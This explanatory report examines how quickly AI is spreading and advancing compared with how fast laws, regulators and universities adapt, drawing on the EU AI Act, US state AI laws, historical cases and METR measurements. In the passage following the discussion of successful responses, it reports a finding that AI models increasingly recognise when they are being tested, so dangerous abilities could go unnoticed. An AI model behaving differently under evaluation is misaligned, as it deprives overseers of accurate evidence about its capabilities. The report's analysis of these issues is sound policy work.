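*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) is more favourable to slowing automation. Workers who lose their jobs need time to find new ones and often can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate, so they automate too fast. Beraja and Zorzi find that if the government can tax automation but can't fully make up for the lack of credit, it should slow automation, by roughly half in their estimates.

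*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) makes the strongest claim about speed. It models AI adoption with the final amount of automation held fixed. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve and is fastest at the halfway point. If *ī* is the share of tasks that firms eventually automate and *κ* is the speed of adoption, the largest yearly flow of displaced workers is *īκ*/4. With *ī* = 0.4, doubling the speed from 0.2 to 0.4 raises this peak from 2 to 4 per cent of workers a year. In the model, displaced workers wait for retraining, and some give up and leave the workforce permanently. Faster adoption makes more of them give up, so two countries that end up with the same technology can have different numbers of people permanently out of work.

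In the simple version of the model, speed has a permanent effect only because Levy Yeyati assumes that people become more likely to give up when many others lose their jobs at the same time, or when wages in the remaining jobs fall. If these conditions made no difference, and each year 30 per cent of the waiting workers found new work and 10 per cent gave up, a quarter of all displaced workers would eventually give up, whether adoption took five years or fifty. The assumption is plausible, because workers displaced in recessions suffer larger losses, but nobody has measured how strong the effect would be for AI. In the model, better retraining raises the best speed of adoption, so a country that invests in it has less reason to slow down.

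Faster change can help the average worker while hurting some workers more severely. *The Labor Market Consequences of Rapid Sectoral Shifts* (Grigsby and Zorzi, 2026) models a gradual shift of jobs from one part of the economy to another and applies the model to the move away from fossil fuels. In the model, finishing the transition in 2050 instead of 2060 reduces workers' average losses because more of them gain from the faster growth of new jobs, but it increases the largest losses by about a fifth. A government most concerned with the worst-affected workers might therefore prefer the slower transition, despite its higher average losses.

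## How long do laws, regulators and schools take to adapt?

Institutions have taken from a few weeks to several decades to respond to a new technology. They need time to notice the problem, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. If the new rule works badly, correcting it takes more time. In the school whose examination includes essays written at home, teachers first have to notice that pupils are using chatbots. The examining board then has to agree on a supervised essay, and schools have to find halls and invigilators. A year later, the board may have to change the time limit because slow writers are failing.

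A rule is written for the conditions its drafters know when they settle the text. If it takes effect *e* years later and stays in force for *c* years before being revised, its age while in force ranges from *e* to *e* + *c* and averages *e* + *c*/2. With *e* = 2 and *c* = 4, the school's regulations are between two and six years old, and four on average. Halving either number lowers the average to three, but the maximum age falls to four if the school revises its regulations twice as often and only to five if it implements them twice as fast.

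The table dates the four stages for several well-known cases. A dash means that the stage has no date yet.

| Case | Someone raises the problem | Decision | Effect | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | February 2020 | June 2024 | February 2025 to August 2028 | July 2026 |
| California's AI law (SB 53) | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | – |
| New York's AI law (RAISE Act) | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | By April 2026 |
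| Illinois's AI law (SB 315) | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 to January 2028 | – |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | May 2013 | – | – | – |
| Seat belts in American cars | 1930s | September 1966 | January 1968 | 1984 |
| Ozone treaty | June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | June 1990 |
| Covid-19 vaccines in the US | January 2020 | December 2020 | December 2020 | April 2021 |
| Year 2000 repairs by the US government | 1971 | February 1998 | December 1999 | January 2000 |

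The dates in the first column are the least certain. Ogburn had the same problem when he tried to date cultural lags. For the three American states, the column gives the date of the first bill on the subject, although people had worried about AI for much longer. An average across these cases would not show how long adaptation usually takes, because they are famous examples rather than a representative sample.

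### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission published its ideas for regulating AI in February 2020 and proposed a law, the AI Act, in April 2021. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about halfway through the negotiations, and legislators added such rules before adopting the Act in June 2024. A quicker decision would have produced a law without separate rules for the most important AI systems of the next few years.

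The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in phases. According to the law firm CMS, bans on certain uses of AI began in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office would begin enforcing the general-purpose rules in August 2026.

The duties for "high-risk" systems are taking the longest to come into effect. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists software that scores exams or sorts job applications as examples of such systems. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the original proposal. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

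CMS attributes the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. This may explain why the rules for general-purpose models took effect before the high-risk duties, even though legislators added them later. A single office in Brussels enforces the general-purpose rules, whereas the high-risk duties depend on many standards bodies and national governments.

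The EU made the change through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as the first formal revision of the Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU separated it from a larger package of reforms so that it could pass before the August deadline. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The amendment took eight months, compared with three years to adopt the Act itself.

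That speed is less impressive if the amendment mostly postponed the Act's requirements. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. White & Case also thinks that businesses have more time but not much less work. Enforcing duties before the standards existed would have been unfair to companies, but the delay means that people such as job applicants must wait another sixteen months for the protection the Act promised them.

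The amendment added one new ban, on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. It takes effect in December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment, whereas the original bans took effect nearly four years after they were proposed. A narrow ban can take effect sooner partly because it doesn't need new technical standards, and legislators could add this one to a bill already under consideration.

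### American states and Congress

In February 2024, California legislators introduced a bill that would have required developers of frontier AI to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic supported SB 53, saw disclosure as a way to give legislators evidence for stricter rules later.

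New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the laws match closely and even define a catastrophe the same way, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Having a model to copy probably helped Illinois decide quickly. FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) records a first version of the bill on 3 February 2026, and the governor signed the final law five months later, on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

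Illinois decided on its AI law, SB 315, much faster than the official record could suggest. The bill was originally about predatory loans, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates it to January 2025. Senators later kept the number and replaced the entire text, as the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* shows. Counting from introduction to signature gives 17 months, but that includes the time before the bill covered AI.

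Large developers in Illinois don't have to publish their safety frameworks or undergo independent audits until January 2028, 18 months after the governor signed the law. Copying from existing laws did not shorten this wait, which is more than three times as long as the state took to decide on the law. Some of the time may be useful for finding auditors, who must be competent and free of conflicts of interest, because neither California nor New York requires such audits.

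Copying laws can also spread mistakes. All three states define frontier models by the same threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than that. If the definition is out of date, each legislature will have to correct it separately. A federal standard could offer a shortcut, because each law lets developers comply through an equivalent one if the state's conditions are met.

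In June 2026, before the laws in New York and Illinois had taken effect, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models. He also judged that early policy efforts were at least a year behind AI's progress, though this is one company head's opinion, not a measurement.

Congress has moved more slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House of Representatives. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious bills on frontier AI, all still proposals. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would almost immediately let the government halt dangerous systems, but most of its other measures would begin only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it at the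 start of 2027, those measures would not begin until the middle of 2028.

The executive branch can act faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body gave frontier developers until 31 December, less than four weeks after the article appeared, to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois's audits begin a year after that deadline. But a future president can usually withdraw an executive policy more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

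### When the delay is a disagreement

Governments quickly noticed the problem of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. A UN expert raised the matter at the Human Rights Council in May 2013, and by November the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed to discuss it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) noted that the agreement came less than a year after activists founded the campaign.

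A decision on autonomous weapons has taken much longer. According to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, the UN's record of the talks, government experts agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. They met for 20 days in 2021 without adopting a substantive report. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 countries agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. That was more than 13 years after the issue first came up.

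Disagreement was the main obstacle in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The convention governing the talks requires consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement, and military powers such as Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons. Brazil's ambassador said in Geneva that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" and that diplomats are very slow, but the UN timeline lists only 62 days of formal expert meetings between 2017 and 2023. The experts could have done the same work within a few months. If AI had advanced half as fast, the talks might have gone no better.

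Countries can save years by negotiating a treaty without its strongest opponents, but those opponents may also be the countries whose weapons matter most. In 1996, landmine talks under the same convention, where any country could veto a ban, failed to produce one. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a treaty 14 months later, in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European countries bordering Russia have since left.

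Car safety rules took even longer. In the 1930s, some American doctors fitted belts to their own cars and urged manufacturers to do the same. Nearly 40,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads by 1937, but car manufacturers and many officials blamed careless drivers. The US Congress passed a national law on vehicle safety in September 1966, ten months after Ralph Nader attacked the industry in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. New cars had to have seat belts from January 1968.

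Even so, only about one driver in seven wore a seat belt in the early 1980s. The original rule had put belts in cars but had not done enough to get people to wear them. In 1984, New York became the first state to make people wear them, and use rose greatly as other states followed.

Airbags took 28 years to go from the first federal proposal to a requirement for every new car. Regulators proposed automatic protection for passengers in 1969. Carmakers fought the rule, regulators delayed it several times, and a new administration cancelled it in 1981. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983. Congress required airbags in a 1991 law that covered all new cars from September 1997. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed some children and small adults, and regulators had to allow weaker ones.

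AI laws seem to have come quickly by comparison. California passed a law on frontier AI less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, although it mostly requires disclosure. So if law is falling further behind AI than it did behind cars, the main reason is probably not that legislators have become slower.

### Three fast responses

The Montreal Protocol is a popular example of rapid international action. In May 1985, three British scientists reported that the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, was thinning sharply over Antarctica every spring. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, limiting the chemicals responsible.

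The response took two years only if counted from 1985. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that these chemicals, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. Counted from that warning, the decision took 13 years, about as long as the autonomous weapons talks have lasted. In the meantime, several countries had banned most spray cans that used the chemicals, and diplomats had negotiated a framework for cooperation. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later argued that the ozone hole had little influence on the talks, because scientists had not yet established its cause.

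The treaty's most useful feature may be how easily countries can correct it. The original version required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals. In June 1990, less than 18 months after the treaty took effect, members agreed to eliminate them by 2000. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the decision binds the countries that voted against it. A small number of companies made most of these chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, had begun to support international limits in 1986.

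American regulators authorised their first Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence and three weeks after receiving the application. Amodei estimates that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process.

Much of the preparation had happened before 2020. Researchers had worked on similar vaccines for years, and in 2004 Congress had created the legal power to authorise medicines in an emergency. Governments also paid manufacturers to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so that companies could test and manufacture them at the same time. The virus was so common that a trial with more than 43,000 participants recorded enough infections to show a clear result within months. A vaccine against a rarer disease would have taken longer to test, however quickly officials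 worked.

Regulators corrected themselves quickly too. In March 2020, they used the same emergency power to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for Covid-19 patients, then withdrew the authorisation in June after the evidence turned out to be poor. In April 2021, they paused one vaccine after finding six cases of a rare blood clot among nearly seven million doses, then resumed it ten days later with a warning. Fast decisions did less harm here because officials kept collecting data and could reverse them without a new law.

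The virus then kept changing. The World Health Organization named the Omicron variant in November 2021, and American regulators authorised a booster adapted to it in August 2022. By early 2023 a newer variant was taking over. Regulators approved a vaccine for that one in September 2023, after its descendants had begun to replace it. The updated vaccines still protected people, but they lagged behind the virus, much as the average great tit lays its eggs later than the best date.

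The Year 2000 computer repairs had the unusual advantage of a deadline that nobody could postpone. Many computers stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in 1971. Most organisations ignored it until the 1990s, and the US president set up a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline. American companies and agencies spent roughly $100 billion, and few serious failures followed.

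It is unclear how much of that spending was necessary. Countries that had prepared far less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems. They may have relied less on computers, or benefited from software that others had already repaired. Either way, the task did not change while programmers worked on it, so a date they fixed in 1997 did not need fixing again in 1998.

People often credit such successes to clear evidence of a problem, prepared tools and a lack of opponents. The Year 2000 problem had all three. The Covid-19 emergency had the first two. The evidence on ozone was less certain, but the strongest industrial opponent of ozone protection eventually dropped its opposition. Car safety suggests that organised opposition can cause long delays by itself, because the deaths were obvious and seat belts were available. This is only a plausible pattern, since the cases are few and were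 chosen because they were conspicuous successes or failures.

AI's dangers are less visible than road deaths, and they may be becoming harder to detect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models more often recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Officials would then take longer to notice a problem, even if they decided faster how to respond.

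### Laws made in a hurry

Bengio and colleagues describe the choice facing governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act too early may commit to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report is meant to help, but a full edition has appeared only about once a year. Between the first and second editions, the length of coding tasks AI could reliably complete rose from under ten minutes to about half an hour. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such efforts remained voluntary.

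A crisis can end a long delay in passing a law. In the autumn of 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The following June, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. It became the foundation of modern drug regulation in the United States. Supporters had first introduced a bill in 1933, and legislators had spent years arguing about the details, so the proposal was nearly ready when the deaths won it enough votes to pass.

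Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 had no such preparation. After a series of attacks that spring, including one on a six-year-old girl in May, the government wrote the law and Parliament passed it by July. It banned certain types of fighting dog, which led to long court disputes over whether particular dogs belonged to those types. If an owner had kept a banned dog illegally, judges had to order it destroyed, however harmless it seemed. Parliament gave judges more discretion six years later, in 1997.

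Experts can also disagree for years about whether a hurried law was a bad one. In July 2002, eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for company accounts. In 2005 the legal scholar Roberta Romano argued that existing research did not support several of its main provisions. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 later papers in 2014 and found signs of better financial reporting, but could not settle whether the law's benefits exceeded its costs.

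These examples suggest that preparation matters more than the time between a crisis and a vote. Governments could draft and debate rules before a crisis, even if they don't yet have the votes to pass them. The examples don't show that slower laws are better on average. The EU spent more than three years on the AI Act and still had to postpone its duties for high-risk systems before they took effect. A proper comparison would need many fast and slow laws on similar subjects and a common measure of quality.

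### Universities since ChatGPT

Schools and universities noticed chatbots almost at once. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks in early January 2023, then reversed the ban in May. This was far faster than legislatures usually act, but the schools had only changed a network setting and had not yet redesigned their assignments or trained their teachers.

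Students also adapted quickly. In surveys of British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, the share who used AI rose from 66 per cent in 2024 to 92 per cent in 2025. Blekhman (2026), in *Universities are failing this AI moment*, reports that it reached 95 per cent in 2026. But students in the 2026 survey were split on whether their university encouraged the use of AI, with 37 per cent thinking it did and 36 per cent thinking it did not.

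The confusion may reflect contradictory policies. California State University renewed a $39 million contract to give ChatGPT to its staff and almost half a million students, while 40 per cent of its teaching staff forbid or discourage AI in class. The University of Chicago, where Blekhman works, gave everyone free access to another chatbot, Claude. Its core social science courses then banned AI, laptops and phones.

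These contradictions are not necessarily a failure, because a laboratory and an introductory philosophy course may need different rules and, as North argued, trying several approaches can show which works best. But Blekhman finds little coordinated guidance. Individual teachers cannot solve every problem alone, because a student may take four courses with four different policies.

Blekhman blames universities' slow adaptation on their usual procedure. A university forms a task force, waits for its report, appoints a second committee to carry out the recommendations, tests them in one department, and reviews them a year later. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a committee spent eight months on its report, which the university's president announced in August 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT, so most of the delay came before the committee began work.

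The MIT committee concluded that take-home essays and problem sets no longer measure what they once did, and that students and teachers increasingly suspect each other of misusing AI. It called for shared guidelines, lasting resources and permanent bodies to support teachers as the technology changes. Blekhman worries that AI may have changed too much by the time MIT puts the recommendations into practice.

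That worry is reasonable for advice on how to use a particular chatbot, because such advice may be obsolete within months. It applies less to permanent bodies, which can revise their advice without starting another eight-month inquiry. It does not apply to the committee's finding about take-home essays, which will become more accurate as chatbots improve. A university that moves its exams into a supervised hall, without phones or laptops, does not have to move them again when a better chatbot appears.

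## How fast is AI changing, and which speed do institutions face?

The speed of change that an institution faces may be very different from the speed that AI researchers measure. The abilities of the best AI systems, the price of a given ability and the number of people using it can change at different rates. The table gives an example for the school with the home-written essays.

| Year | Marks for the best AI essay | Price of a 60-mark AI essay | Pupils using AI |
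|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | £500 | None |
| 2 | 85 | £50 | 2% |
| 3 | 90 | £5 | 10% |
| 4 | 92 | Free | 80% |

The best AI essay improves by 25 marks between the first and second years, when hardly any pupils pay for one. It improves by only 2 marks between the third and fourth, but that is when most pupils start using AI and the grades lose their meaning. Someone who tracked only the best systems would think the pressure on the school was easing. A police unit that investigates online fraud might face the change three years earlier, because one criminal willing to pay £500 can do harm long before most people use the technology.

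### The best systems

To calculate time horizons, METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs, which is usually several times longer than the AI takes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and times those who succeed. It then gives an AI system six attempts at each task and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

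*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, roughly tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

The pace had not slowed by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. Growth from 50 minutes to 40 hours in about a year and a half fits this rate, since it is a 48-fold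 increase, or between five and six doublings. METR changed its tasks in between because the previous set could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, so the comparison is rough.

Part of the earlier growth in AI time horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This cannot explain the growth since March 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

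The time horizon mainly covers tasks that a computer can mark automatically. AI companies can train models more easily on these tasks, because they can reward correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, automatic tests can overstate a model's ability. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

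Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests of AI models. Its trend steepened in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend may have changed again in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Two or three models above the old trend are too few to show how steep a new one would be.

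The most dramatic rise was on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But a percentage score can exaggerate the speed of progress. If most problems in a test are about equally hard, a moderate improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. After that, the test can't measure further progress.

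### What a doubled score means

Scores on Epoch's index can be compared by their differences but not their ratios, so a score of 174 does not indicate twice the capability of a score of 87. In the statistical model behind the index, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), each AI system has a capability *C* and each test has a difficulty *D*. A system's expected score on a test depends on the difference, *C* − *D*. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in degrees Celsius.

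The time horizon does have a natural zero, so a doubling is meaningful, but it doesn't double the work of any particular institution. Consider an office that handles complaints against banks. A customer needs about an hour to write a good complaint, so an AI system with a two-hour horizon can probably write one. When the horizon grows from 20 hours to 40, the office may notice no change. But if a popular banking app adds a button that drafts and sends complaints, the office could receive ten times as many in a month, even if AI hasn't advanced.

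The office's workload is the number of people using AI for complaints, times the number of complaints each person sends, times the hours each complaint takes to resolve. AI capability affects all three, but so do price, convenience and the office's procedures. Better models could even reduce the workload of an office that uses AI to sort its letters.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Much of the concern about speed comes from the possibility that AI is accelerating AI research. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews at the company and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff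 numbers and AI use.

The main published measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

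Outsiders can check only part of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR accepts no payment from the companies it studies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

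The acceleration may also have come from a new training method that Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, rather than from AI speeding up its own development. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still weak at the time. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar factor. This explanation fits the public scores well, but it doesn't account for why METR, which has seen the private evidence, attributes most of the acceleration to AI. METR does think that other factors probably contributed at the start.

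The two explanations lead to different predictions for institutions. If Anthropic has moved once to a faster but steady pace, an institution with a fixed delay will end up twice as far behind as before and stay there. If better AI keeps speeding up AI research, progress will continue to accelerate and the institution will keep falling further behind.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the second possibility very seriously. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She argues that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves far more. Suppose that capability grows at a rate *a* + *c*, where *a* comes from better algorithms and *c* from more training compute. If *c* stays the same and the total doubles, algorithms must now improve at a rate of 2*a* + *c*, which is

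2 + *c*/*a*

times as fast as before. If *c* is between half of *a* and equal to it, that factor is 2.5 to 3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve *k* times as fast takes *k*² times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts *k* at 2 to 3, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when progress is quick, so she guesses that the factor is now about 10. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

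The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, which METR also considers possible, researchers would need to work only 2 to 3 times as fast under the same formula. Cotra's most alarming conclusion is that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion also assumes that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce the next one at least as quickly.

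Anthropic's own figures are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as in 2021–2025. Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the hardest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test that asks each model to make training code run faster, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. But code output is an imperfect measure of progress. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that an eightfold increase in code output implies that coding agents had made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

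According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic estimated in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this estimate than before because its models were reaching the top of its tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it already had.

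Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. If those evaluators could publish their findings, institutions would have a better idea of what was coming.

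### Falling costs

The price of a given ability falls partly because developers find better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if one company needs $60 million of computing power to train a model this year, another could train an equally capable one for $10 million next year and less than $2 million the year after. Many companies may therefore soon be able to develop abilities that only a few can afford to develop now. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the frontier.

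Users also benefit from falling prices. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

Hardware still limits how much AI people can run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the amount of AI agent work the world's chips can support grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' basic computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents can exceed that capacity only if developers also make models that need less computing power for the same task.

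### Why adoption may be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve much faster. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people and organisations to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough at one stage doesn't remove the delays at the next.

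Products take time because a system that usually works may not be reliable enough to sell. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to start with small trials and expand gradually because they could not risk many accidents to collect data. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to test each new system themselves.

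Finally, organisations often have to change how they work before a technology is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example from the economic historian Paul David, who studied American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began supplying electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

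At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. Machines still had to stand close to the shafts, and a fault could stop many at once. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and repair one machine while the others ran. But that meant building a new factory, which made little sense while the old one was still profitable. Productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

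Some experts have expected a similar delay for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers expected very slow adoption. But a year earlier the gap was 104 years, and small changes in wording can shift such answers by a decade or more. The survey also predates almost all of the progress described above.

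### Adoption in 2026

AI has spread among individuals much faster than electric motors spread among factories. Stewart reports that near-daily AI use more than doubled. This is better evidence of rapid adoption than the number of people who have ever tried AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that many of those people barely use it. In August 2024, for example, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

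Programmers and mathematicians have taken up AI particularly quickly. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-sharing website GitHub with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its own agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week on it, although they are probably keener on AI than most programmers. By November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

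These users had advantages over the factory owners. They already owned computers, could start without anyone's permission and could often check the results by running a program or reading a proof. Many also worked alone or in small teams, so they had less to reorganise.

Companies have found it harder. *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that only 22 per cent of S&P 500 companies, which are large American firms, disclosed that their boards oversee AI. In the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller firms, the figure was 6 per cent. These figures suggest that many companies have not yet changed how they are run. They do not measure how much a company uses AI, since employees may use it every day without the board's attention.

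Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and other automated systems to replace experienced engineers, but quality was lower than it expected. It then rehired veterans, who trained the systems and younger staff, and it later came first in a vehicle quality ranking. Like the early electric factories, Ford gained little from the new machines until it changed the work around them. But it seems to have corrected its mistake within a few years rather than decades.

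AI's own weaknesses also limit how quickly organisations can use it. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Few employers know more about AI than Epoch AI does, so a lack of expertise can't be the main reason for this result.

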